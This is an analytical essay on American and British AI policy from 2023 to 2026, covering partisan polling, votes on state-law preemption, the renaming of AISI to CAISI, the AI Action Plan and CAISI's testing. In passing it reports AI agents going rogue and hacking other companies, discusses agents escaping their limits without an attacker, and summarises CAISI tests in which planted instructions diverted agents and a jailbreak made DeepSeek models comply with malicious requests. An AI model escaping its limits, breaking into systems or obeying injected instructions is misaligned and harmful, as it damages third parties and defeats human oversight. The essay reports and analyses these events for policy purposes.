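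The AI Policy Institute's questions do not include any trade-offs, and almost anyone will agree that a machine should have an off switch (88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans did). Agreement weakens when a question includes a trade-off. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead.

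Several of these polls also call for caution because they were taken after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems. By then the worry may have spread well beyond the people who held it in 2023. Pew's series, which goes back to 2021, is the best evidence about the years when Biden's officials were speaking, and it does not support the idea that ordinary Republicans were unconcerned.

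Voters may not see AI as a party issue. In an Annenberg survey reported by the Miami Herald (2026), about 22 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump. In an AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI. But Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (22 September 2026) gave Democrats a significant advantage among voters. If Rasmussen is right, the issue may become more partisan than it was when Trump returned to office.

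### What politicians of each party did

Politicians can hold views their voters do not share, and a few of them can block a policy most people want, so their votes and bills are a separate test of whether the concern was partisan.

In May 2025 House Republicans passed Trump's large tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. One of them, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to keep a version of it by linking it to federal broadband money, and he negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. She then withdrew her support and offered an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Cruz voted for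 it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

The vote is strong evidence that Republican senators did not want to forbid all state regulation of AI, but much weaker evidence that they were concerned about catastrophic risk. Blackburn was mainly concerned about children and about musicians, whose voices Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. Many Republicans defend the power of states on any subject, and some senators probably joined the majority once the result was clear. Trump did not accept the outcome, and in December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

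Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is a better case because he addressed the dangers directly. In September 2023, about seven weeks before Biden signed his order, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed a framework stricter than anything Biden ever asked Congress for. It would have required companies to get a licence to develop the most sophisticated general-purpose models.

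Two years later the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced system without taking part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and requires testing for loss of control. Hawley, a Republican, was thus co-sponsoring a binding rule on a danger that Biden's order had covered in 20 words. Two senators are a small sample, and Hawley is often more willing than his colleagues to regulate technology companies. But he and the four Republicans who sponsored the 2024 bill on AISI make it hard to say that only Democrats were worried.

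Democrats also disagreed among themselves. In 2024 California's Democratic-controlled legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

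Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Newsom objected to the cost and design of the rules, much as many Republicans did. If the concern were partisan, we would expect a Democratic governor to sign strict rules on catastrophic risk passed by a Democratic legislature.

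### Did the equity measures sink the rest?

Some people who wanted the tests to last think Biden made a tactical mistake by putting measures against discrimination in the same order as measures against weapons. They argue that this gave Republicans a reason to reject the whole order. Defense One's (2024) short account of what the order had done covers both kinds of measure, moving from safety test reports, required under a defence law, to a rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

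There is evidence that Republican objections were more about censorship and left-wing ideas than about safety testing. Trump's first complaint in Iowa concerned censorship, and the Republican platform criticized left-wing ideas. Some Republicans separated these issues from testing when they could. The Senate Commerce Committee added an amendment against "equitable" design requirements to the 2024 AISI bill and still approved the testing institute. In the 2026 polls, voters of the two parties also agree most closely on testing.

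However, Republicans also objected to the part of the order that dealt with catastrophe. In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), Trump's staff accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control" and of setting burdensome requirements for companies that develop and deploy AI. The order's main requirements for developers came from its safety provisions, not its equity sections. If the staff meant what they wrote, they were objecting to the safety rules.

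Measures without equity content did not fare much better. SB 1047 had none and failed. The AISI bill lost some of its equity language and failed too. Trump also cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, which had nothing to do with discrimination. An order limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have drawn less anger, but it would have faced the same objections to cost and to government by decree, and Trump would still have wanted to undo a Biden policy. He would probably have revoked it too, perhaps later and with less controversy. Leaving out the equity measures would also have weakened support among the many Democrats and civil rights groups who cared more about those measures than about hypothetical bioweapons.

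Covering both subjects in one order probably mattered more for what Republicans had to explain. It let Trump reject the order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" without taking a position on whether the government should test AI models' ability to help with biological weapons. His officials could not avoid that question for long, because AISI was still running such tests when they took charge of it.

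## What changed when safety became security

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept AISI's testing work but took "safety" out of its name and described most of its tasks in terms of security. On the preserved reading, part of the earlier concern about AI risk survived in this form. But "safety" and "security" cover different dangers, so some concerns were much easier to carry over than others.

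### Two overlapping words

In policy documents, safety covers harm from any cause, including a system's own failures, while security usually assumes an adversary or a threat to the state. In aviation, a cracked wing is a safety problem and a hijacker is a security problem. Laboratories that handle germs use "biosafety" for preventing accidental infection and "biosecurity" for preventing theft and misuse. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the American switch is easy to miss in Chinese translation.

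"Security" has two meanings in AI policy. It can mean protecting AI systems from attack and theft, which is how Biden defined "AI security" in his 2024 memorandum. It can also mean protecting the country from what people do with AI. Trump combined these meanings in his June 2026 order, published by the Federal Register, which refers to both external threats and theft by adversaries.

In slides on NIST's website, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for American intelligence agencies, sorted AI incidents by whether anyone had attacked the system. Unintentional incidents included discrimination, user error and decisions a system had no authority to make. Intentional ones included data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.

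Safety and security overlap when someone deliberately uses AI to hurt people, and when an attacker exploits a fault in an AI system. For example, an email assistant that obeys any instruction it reads has a safety flaw, which becomes a security problem once a thief emails it a request for the owner's passwords. Safety also covers accidents and unfair decisions, while security also covers the theft of a harmless but valuable model.

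### From AISI to CAISI

In early 2025, before AISI was renamed, it was unclear whether the institute would survive. In February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST employees still in their probationary period expected to lose their jobs at any moment, and that the cuts would gut AISI. Most of AISI's staff were on probation because the institute was so new (Axios, 2025). The government was dismissing probationary workers in many agencies at the time, so the threat to AISI is weak evidence of what anyone thought about AI. Fortune (2025) pointed out that gutting the institute would not fit well with Lutnick's praise for NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing.

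AISI survived, and on 3 June Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It would stay inside NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he gave it six tasks:

- help write guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that may threaten national security;
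- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign systems;
- look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control;
- develop and run tests with other parts of government, including the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies;
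- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

The institute was still to be the industry's main contact in government, and testing was still voluntary, as under Biden. Its tasks concerning adversaries' models and foreign regulation broke more clearly with its earlier role.

Lutnick told CAISI to focus its national security tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" allow for other dangers, but Lutnick left out discrimination, privacy and system autonomy, which Biden's 2024 memorandum had named as subjects for testing.

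"Demonstrable" is probably the most restrictive word in the passage. A tester can show that a model finds software flaws by giving it software and counting the flaws it finds. In June 2025 testers had no comparably simple way to show that a model would evade its operators. So the word favoured dangers that testers already knew how to measure, whether or not Lutnick intended to exclude the others.

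Lutnick explained the change confusingly. He complained that earlier officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", then promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". In a June commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory and summed up the change as one from safety to secure innovation. Lutnick may have meant that Biden's officials had used security as cover for policing speech, but examples of that are harder to find in AISI's published tests.

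### New wording for research partners

Months before the renaming, NIST changed its instructions to outside scientists who worked with AISI. WIRED reported the change in a story that EMEA Tribune reposted, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The scientists belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advised on how to measure AI systems. In the new membership agreement, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

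NIST also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and on tools for tracing where content came from. This was more than a change of vocabulary, because Biden's 2023 order had asked for a report on such methods. Officials could easily have kept the work under the heading of security, since foreign propagandists and fraudsters can use deepfakes. Their decision to drop it suggests that they associated it with disinformation policy and the dispute over censorship.

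The agreement set the terms for cooperation with AISI. It left members free to study fairness in their own laboratories, but a scientist looking for government partners would have had a reason to describe that research differently.

The consortium then did little publicly for a long time. It had started in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280, according to FedScoop, which found it unclear what the group had been doing. At the end of May 2026, NIST relaunched it without "safety" in its name and required existing members to sign an amendment. The agency said the new name would "reflect the group's newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption (quoted in The National, 2026), and that the change would help it carry out the AI Action Plan. NIST also restarted the consortium's earlier task group on chemical and biological security, but not its work on fairness.

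### Britain's change of name

Britain had renamed its own institute almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the dangers the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

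Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. The staff may have concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks all along, but the official remit had been much wider. The government had said in November 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks of AI, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

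Kyle explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025), and more fully in a written statement to Parliament on 24 February. He said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a competition that funded ways to reduce it and through work on checking AI systems before organisations adopt them (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He thus moved bias out of the institute's remit but kept it as a government concern. Lutnick named no other office to take over the subjects he left out.

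Kyle's version of security also included loss of control, a danger that can arise without an adversary. Citing the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, he said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore them.

The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the AI Security Institute's planned partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It thought the government was turning its attention to military uses of frontier AI, and warned that such systems had security flaws. Kyle belonged to the Labour Party, whose politicians had no stake in the American argument about "woke AI", yet he took bias out of the AI Security Institute's remit. That makes it harder to treat "security" as a purely Republican term. He may have wanted to please Washington, but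 he also had domestic reasons, since he linked the change to economic growth and public confidence in AI.

### Four test cases

The new vocabulary's limits are easier to see with particular harms. The table applies three official descriptions to four of them.

| Case | Biden's 2024 definition of AI safety | Lutnick's tasks for CAISI | Kyle's account of the British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Covered | Covered | Covered |
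| A hiring tool is biased against some applicants | Covered | Not covered | Left to other officials |
| A foreign model repeats its government's line | Arguably covered | Covered if the country is an adversary | Unclear |
| An AI agent escapes its limits with no attacker involved | Covered | Covered only in part | Covered |

Officials can describe the pathogen case equally well as a safety problem or a security problem. In both descriptions, a model makes it easier for someone who wants to cause mass death. Lutnick's language leaves a small gap, since it does not obviously cover a careful scientist who follows a model's bad advice and accidentally infects a colleague. But testers who measure what a model knows about dangerous organisms will learn something about that danger too.

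The language of security doesn't cover the biased hiring tool because nobody is attacking anyone. American law still forbids many kinds of discrimination by employers, whatever software they use, but none of CAISI's tasks includes testing such tools. The word "bias" stayed in use but came to refer to a model's political slant. If a foreign saboteur corrupted the hiring tool's training data so that it rejected the same applicants, In-Q-Tel's categories would make this an intentional incident and a security official could take it up, although the applicants would have lost the same jobs either way.

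Lutnick's vocabulary is better suited than Biden's to foreign models that spread their governments' views. Biden's order covered foreigners who rented American computing power, but not Americans who used foreign models. Lutnick made examining adversaries' systems a separate task, and CAISI has since evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NIST. But because that task is defined by the word "adversary", it would not clearly cover a model that repeated the French government's line, or an American model that repeated Washington's. Kyle promised to test models from any country, but he said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech, so it is hard to say how the institute would treat propaganda.

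### Why the escaped agent is hard to classify

By the summer of 2026, an AI agent escaping without an attacker was no longer hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such a break-in looks like a cyberattack to the company that was hacked but is a malfunction to the agent's developer. Security officials usually ask who the attacker is, what he wants and how to deter him, and those questions have no good answers if no person wanted the break-in.

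NIST's cybersecurity staff had run into a related problem that spring while considering updates to their guidance on cyber incidents. According to Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, NIST shared a working definition with CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, in which an AI system is the victim or target of an incident. Nelson also described AI as a deceiver that serves an attacker, such as by writing fraudulent emails, or serves a defender as a decoy. An agent that breaks out on its own fits neither description. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also wrote that existing response frameworks such as NIST's do not adequately address "uncontrollable abnormal behavior".

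CAISI could examine part of the problem through its cyber tests, because an agent needs hacking skill to break into a company. But those tests measure what a model can do, and the danger also depends on what it does without being asked. A model that hacks only on command could get the same score as one that hacks whenever it would help finish a task. Lutnick told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems.

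The language of security also makes it awkward to say who is responsible, because it sorts people into those who need protection and those who threaten them, and American AI companies belong to the protected group. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department created a task force in November 2026 to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Those categories do not cover an honest American company that loses control of its own agent.

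Security vocabulary can also describe an escaped agent, however. Security engineers already guard against dishonest employees by limiting access and watching for odd behaviour, and they can treat a model the same way without deciding whether it has motives. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from May 2026 (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quoted the Action Plan's call to prepare for what happens "if systems fail", which does not require an attacker. In the September accord, companies promised to stop their tools from entering technical systems "in unintended ways". The centre then issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, according to a NIST news list. American officials therefore found ways to describe escaped agents without returning to the term "AI safety", but mostly after agents had begun to escape.

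### Did the new name protect the work?

Some supporters of testing were relieved in June 2025. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned to fund AISI, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support. On this view, the old name attracted attacks, such as Ted Cruz's, that had little to do with testing, and a new name was a concession Todd Young had already offered.

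Later events give this view some support. In 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, adding to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This meant it could test models from more of the leading American companies than AISI ever had. But nobody can show that the new name made the difference. Lutnick had admired NIST's AI work before he took office and might have protected AISI under its old name.

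Carvao argued the opposite in an opinion piece of 3 July, a month after the announcement, saying that the renaming marked a turn from reducing long-term risk and holding companies accountable toward innovation, speed and competition. The strongest evidence for this is that fairness, privacy and content labelling disappeared from the lists of tasks and skills, which affected what the government asked scientists to do. The partisan reading explains these changes well, since they follow earlier Republican complaints about bias and censorship.

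It is harder to show that the renaming drove out the people who studied those harms. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described departures and the lack of a permanent head, but not what the people who left had worked on. AISI's published tests had not covered bias anyway. Part of what the institute lost in 2025 was work it had permission to do but had hardly begun.

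The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. In 2024 AISI had published results from its tests of American models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages executive discretion and secrecy, and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Officials who think of test results as security information, rather than as safety information the public should be warned about, have a reason to keep them from adversaries. That may explain why the centre stopped publishing, but so may its lack of a leader or of staff.

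The comparison with Britain suggests that funding matters more than whether an institute has "safety" or "security" in its name. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Kyle put "security" in the name of a well-funded institute and kept loss of control within its remit. Lutnick's centre has neither word in its name, and its staff would have struggled to cover every danger on a broader list.

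### "Super intelligence"

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 is a useful comparison because it told agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" and left nearly everything else alone. He wanted a grander term, and said that morning, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). A week earlier he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. But section 3 of the order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "super intelligence" as anything covered by the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. In federal documents the term therefore includes simple prediction software as well as the most capable models.

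Agencies quickly put "super intelligence" in their names. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists Lutnick's six tasks with "AI" changed to "SI" and a few other small edits. The Pentagon renamed its AI office in November and said that its programmes would continue "uninterrupted", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Marine Corps told its personnel that rules on security, privacy and responsible use stayed the same. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency edited the day after Trump signed the order, still uses the older term in its link to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

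When Lutnick renamed AISI in June 2025, he also published a list of duties that added some tasks to those it had under Biden and dropped some kinds of harm, so the renaming came with a real change of policy. Trump's new term, "super intelligence", has so far brought no such change and has been slow to catch on outside government. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53 percent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence".

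Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that adopted the new term, gives it a narrower meaning. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he uses it for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways, while "artificial intelligence" also covers chess programs and spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition for Congress and to assess whether it should replace the current one. The new name could have a practical effect if Congress adopted something like Hammond's meaning throughout federal law, because statutes that now apply to AI might no longer cover an ordinary hiring tool.

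## What the AI Action Plan kept, changed and dropped

Seven weeks after Lutnick renamed AISI, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. Trump's advisers on science and technology (Michael Kratsios), AI and cryptocurrency (David Sacks) and national security (Marco Rubio) signed it. Their introduction, which think tank researchers annotated for CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), opens with a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The rest of the plan consists mostly of recommendations to named agencies, so it is easier to compare with Biden's documents than Vance's speech is.

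The Plan has more than 90 policy goals, according to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. They fall under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes them as nonbinding. The Plan is therefore good evidence of what the White House wanted in July 2025, but judging how much of it agencies carried out requires looking at what they did afterward.

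An administration can keep the words of an earlier policy, for example by repeating that AI might help someone build a weapon. It can keep the programme by continuing to fund tests for that danger. It can also keep the obligation, so that companies, laboratories or agencies are still required to act. Any of these can survive without the others. In 2025 Trump's officials called one set of Biden's rules onerous but left much of its structure in force. They also promised a stricter version of another rule and missed their own deadline.

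### Eight measures compared

| Measure | Under Biden | Under Trump, to late 2026 | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting by AI developers | Continuing reports on training, security and red-team results | Ended with the order; BIS never finished its rule | No federal duty |
| Government evaluation of frontier models | Voluntary tests led by AISI | CAISI tests models from more companies, still by consent, but has stopped publishing its assessments | Words and programme |
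| DNA-synthesis screening | A condition of federal research funding | Trump ordered a stricter framework in May 2025; his staff missed the August deadline | Words, with the obligation in doubt |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance, with an added guide to generative AI | NIST still offers it; the Plan called for deletions | Programme |
| Agencies' own use of AI | Budget-office memo M-24-10 | Memo M-25-21, with a shorter list of safeguards | A narrower obligation |
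| Shared research computing | A pilot programme | The Plan backed the pilot and a permanent operation | Programme |
| October 2024 National Security Memorandum | AI adoption, with testing deadlines | Trump replaced it in June 2026 | Some words |
| November 2024 Biden-Xi statement | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A broader understanding on military decisions, with no written text | Words |

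Trump's officials dropped far more of the duties Biden had put on companies than of those the government had put on itself, which fits their stated objection to burdens on industry. The number of measures that survived is a poor guide to how much of Biden's policy remained, because the reporting duty they dropped was the main way the government could make developers disclose anything.

### Duties on companies, agencies and laboratories

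*2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy of the Plan in AGORA, a database of AI laws, refers to the reporting duty only indirectly, by crediting Trump with rescinding an order that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The word "foreshadowed" suggests an objection to what the order might lead to as well as to what it required. There was some reason for this, since Biden had asked for advice on regulating models that could help people make weapons. The Plan also tells agencies to look for more rules to repeal, and calls for a review of the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, began under Biden.

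The Plan also recommended collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It recommended nothing similar for American projects. No federal rule required American laboratories to report what they were building, so officials would have to rely on companies' consent.

In March 2024 Biden's budget office issued memo M-24-10 on the government's own use of AI. Agencies had until December of that year to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. Trump's budget office replaced the memo with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025.

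The new memo from Trump's budget office kept chief AI officers, public lists of the ways agencies use AI, and the principle that a system must meet minimum standards before an agency relies on it for serious decisions. Those standards include testing before use, a written assessment of the system's likely effects, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The budget office merged Biden's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into one called "high-impact", and gave agencies another year to comply. It dropped the specific instructions to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. Assessments must still consider civil rights and privacy.

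Three months after Trump's memo, the AI Action Plan praised the budget office for "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". The office had reduced the rules, but much of their structure remained. The wording on discrimination changed much more than the procedures did. Under the memo, someone wrongly refused a benefit by an agency's software may still have a right to human review, but the agency no longer has to check in the same way whether the software refuses some groups more often.

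By contrast, the Plan's language on DNA screening was stronger, but its position was weaker in practice. The Biden White House's April 2024 framework relied on suppliers attesting that they screened orders and customers. The Plan called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers with robust screening, and for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also proposed that the White House science office work out how suppliers could share data about suspicious customers, because a customer rejected by one company can otherwise try another.

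On paper this goes further than anything in Biden's order. But in an order of 5 May 2025 on biological research, Trump had already told his science office to revise or replace Biden's framework within 90 days. That deadline passed less than two weeks after the Plan appeared, with no replacement. Laboratories and suppliers were left with a rule the president had marked for replacement and a promise of a better one. The episode suggests that officials of both parties took AI-assisted biological weapons seriously, since Trump's drafters had no need to ask for more than Biden had. But as with reporting under Biden, officials described a danger as grave and then failed to finish the rule.

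### Programmes the White House found useful

The National AI Research Resource gives academic researchers computing power, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. Biden's order had told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot. The AI Action Plan called for technology companies to contribute more and for a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run the resource in the long term. Later in 2025 the foundation invited proposals for an operations centre. The two administrations had little to disagree about, since Congress had asked for a study of the idea before Biden took office and cheaper computing for American scientists serves "leadership" and "dominance" equally well.

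Congress also ordered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, in a law passed during Trump's first term. The framework is a voluntary guide that helps organisations identify and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use. The Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. It did not object to the framework itself or ask NIST to remove the advice on harmful bias. At the end of September 2026, NIST still listed the framework among its main work on AI, along with a proposed supplement on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

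The government kept working on misinformation even where officials disliked the word. The Plan called for a new role for NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which the agency relaunched in 2026 with six task groups. One group will work with the intelligence agencies' research arm on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning in language models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The aim is to make the models useful to intelligence analysts. So NIST can study false statements as a defect in a tool the government wants to use, but policing them as a harm to the public remains out of favour.

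The AI Action Plan treated jobs more seriously than Vance had in Paris. It recommended quick retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI and a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on workers, including scenarios for a range of possible impacts. It also called AI-generated fakes a risk, chiefly because false evidence could mislead a court. These passages resemble the studies Biden had requested, but with a narrower idea of who might be hurt. This is further evidence that the administration kept concerns it could describe without the language of equity or disinformation.

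### Testing for national security risks

The AI Action Plan comes closest to Biden's language on catastrophic misuse near its end. It says the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model covered nearly the same weapons, but its first example concerned amateurs, while the Plan's passage gives more attention to foreign adversaries.

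This emphasis affects the reason for testing American models. The AI Action Plan argues that because American companies lead, the risks in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have. On that reasoning, an American model is worth testing even if its maker is trustworthy, because the results help defence officials prepare for a Chinese model with the same abilities a year later. The argument allowed an administration that had attacked safety rules to continue the tests without accusing American companies of endangering anyone. It gives much less reason to test for a fault found in only one company's model.

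The AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to lead the evaluations in partnership with developers, with help from agencies that understand weapons and cyberattacks. It mentions CAISI in more than a dozen recommendations, on subjects from data center security to incident response, and directs agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for the center. CAISI would also advise other agencies on evaluating AI and convene them at least twice a year. The plan recommends that, over time, regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This could be a route back to obligations, although the plan sets no deadline for it.

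CAISI did some of this work with little money and unstable management. In February 2025, when it was still called AISI, it announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers. The first result, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, appeared in October 2026. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to rise with the risk and fall with the likely benefit, but found no such pattern.

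According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the White House forced out Collin Burns after four days as director in April 2026 because of his ties to Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Burns had been a researcher at one of the few companies that build frontier models, so he was the kind of person the Plan had told agencies to hire. The Pentagon had in effect blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Burns's removal seems to have had more to do with that dispute than with any view about testing.

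Officials also disagreed about who should control the results. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that in May the Commerce Department took down its announcement that the three companies had agreed to let CAISI test their models, less than a week after publishing it. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that in June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials instructed CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out Trump's new order on testing. Hindustan Times carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI's internal testing continued. If the account is right, the instruction explains the silence better than CAISI's lack of staff does.

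The White House then moved closer to running CAISI itself. By October it planned to have three senior CAISI officials transferred to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The administration would hardly fight over testing if it thought testing was pointless. But the programme now serves officials who want to know what models can do, and it has stopped telling the public what it learns.

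### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

One kind of assessment did reach the public. The AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish results where appropriate. AI researchers normally use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the aims its designers intend. The Plan's recommendations use the word about models only in this passage, where it means agreement with a foreign party.

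At the end of September 2025 CAISI published its first large evaluation of this kind, and Lutnick credited the Plan. Its staff compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models generally did better, especially at software engineering and cyber tasks. The security results were more striking:

- CAISI's testers planted malicious instructions to divert AI agents from their tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey.
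- The testers also used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model then complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models used for comparison.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives that CAISI tested for.

The last result concerns the dispute about values, and the other two are safety findings, though not labelled as such. But Lutnick presented the findings as a warning against relying on foreign AI, which suited American companies. The evaluation is good evidence that CAISI kept its technical skills and that its staff still thought misuse worth measuring. It is weaker evidence that the leadership cared about misuse for its own sake, because a report that embarrassed a Chinese competitor carried no political risk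 in Washington.

The White House held back from acting on the warning. According to Straight Arrow News, officials considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a list that requires Americans to get a licence to use their software, issuing a public advisory to discourage companies from using Chinese models, and ordering American hosts to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. None of the three was adopted, because other officials feared they would harm innovation. Sacks argued in July 2026 that the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, whose paid products compete with free Chinese models. His objection closely resembles Vance's complaint in Paris about incumbents who ask for safety rules.

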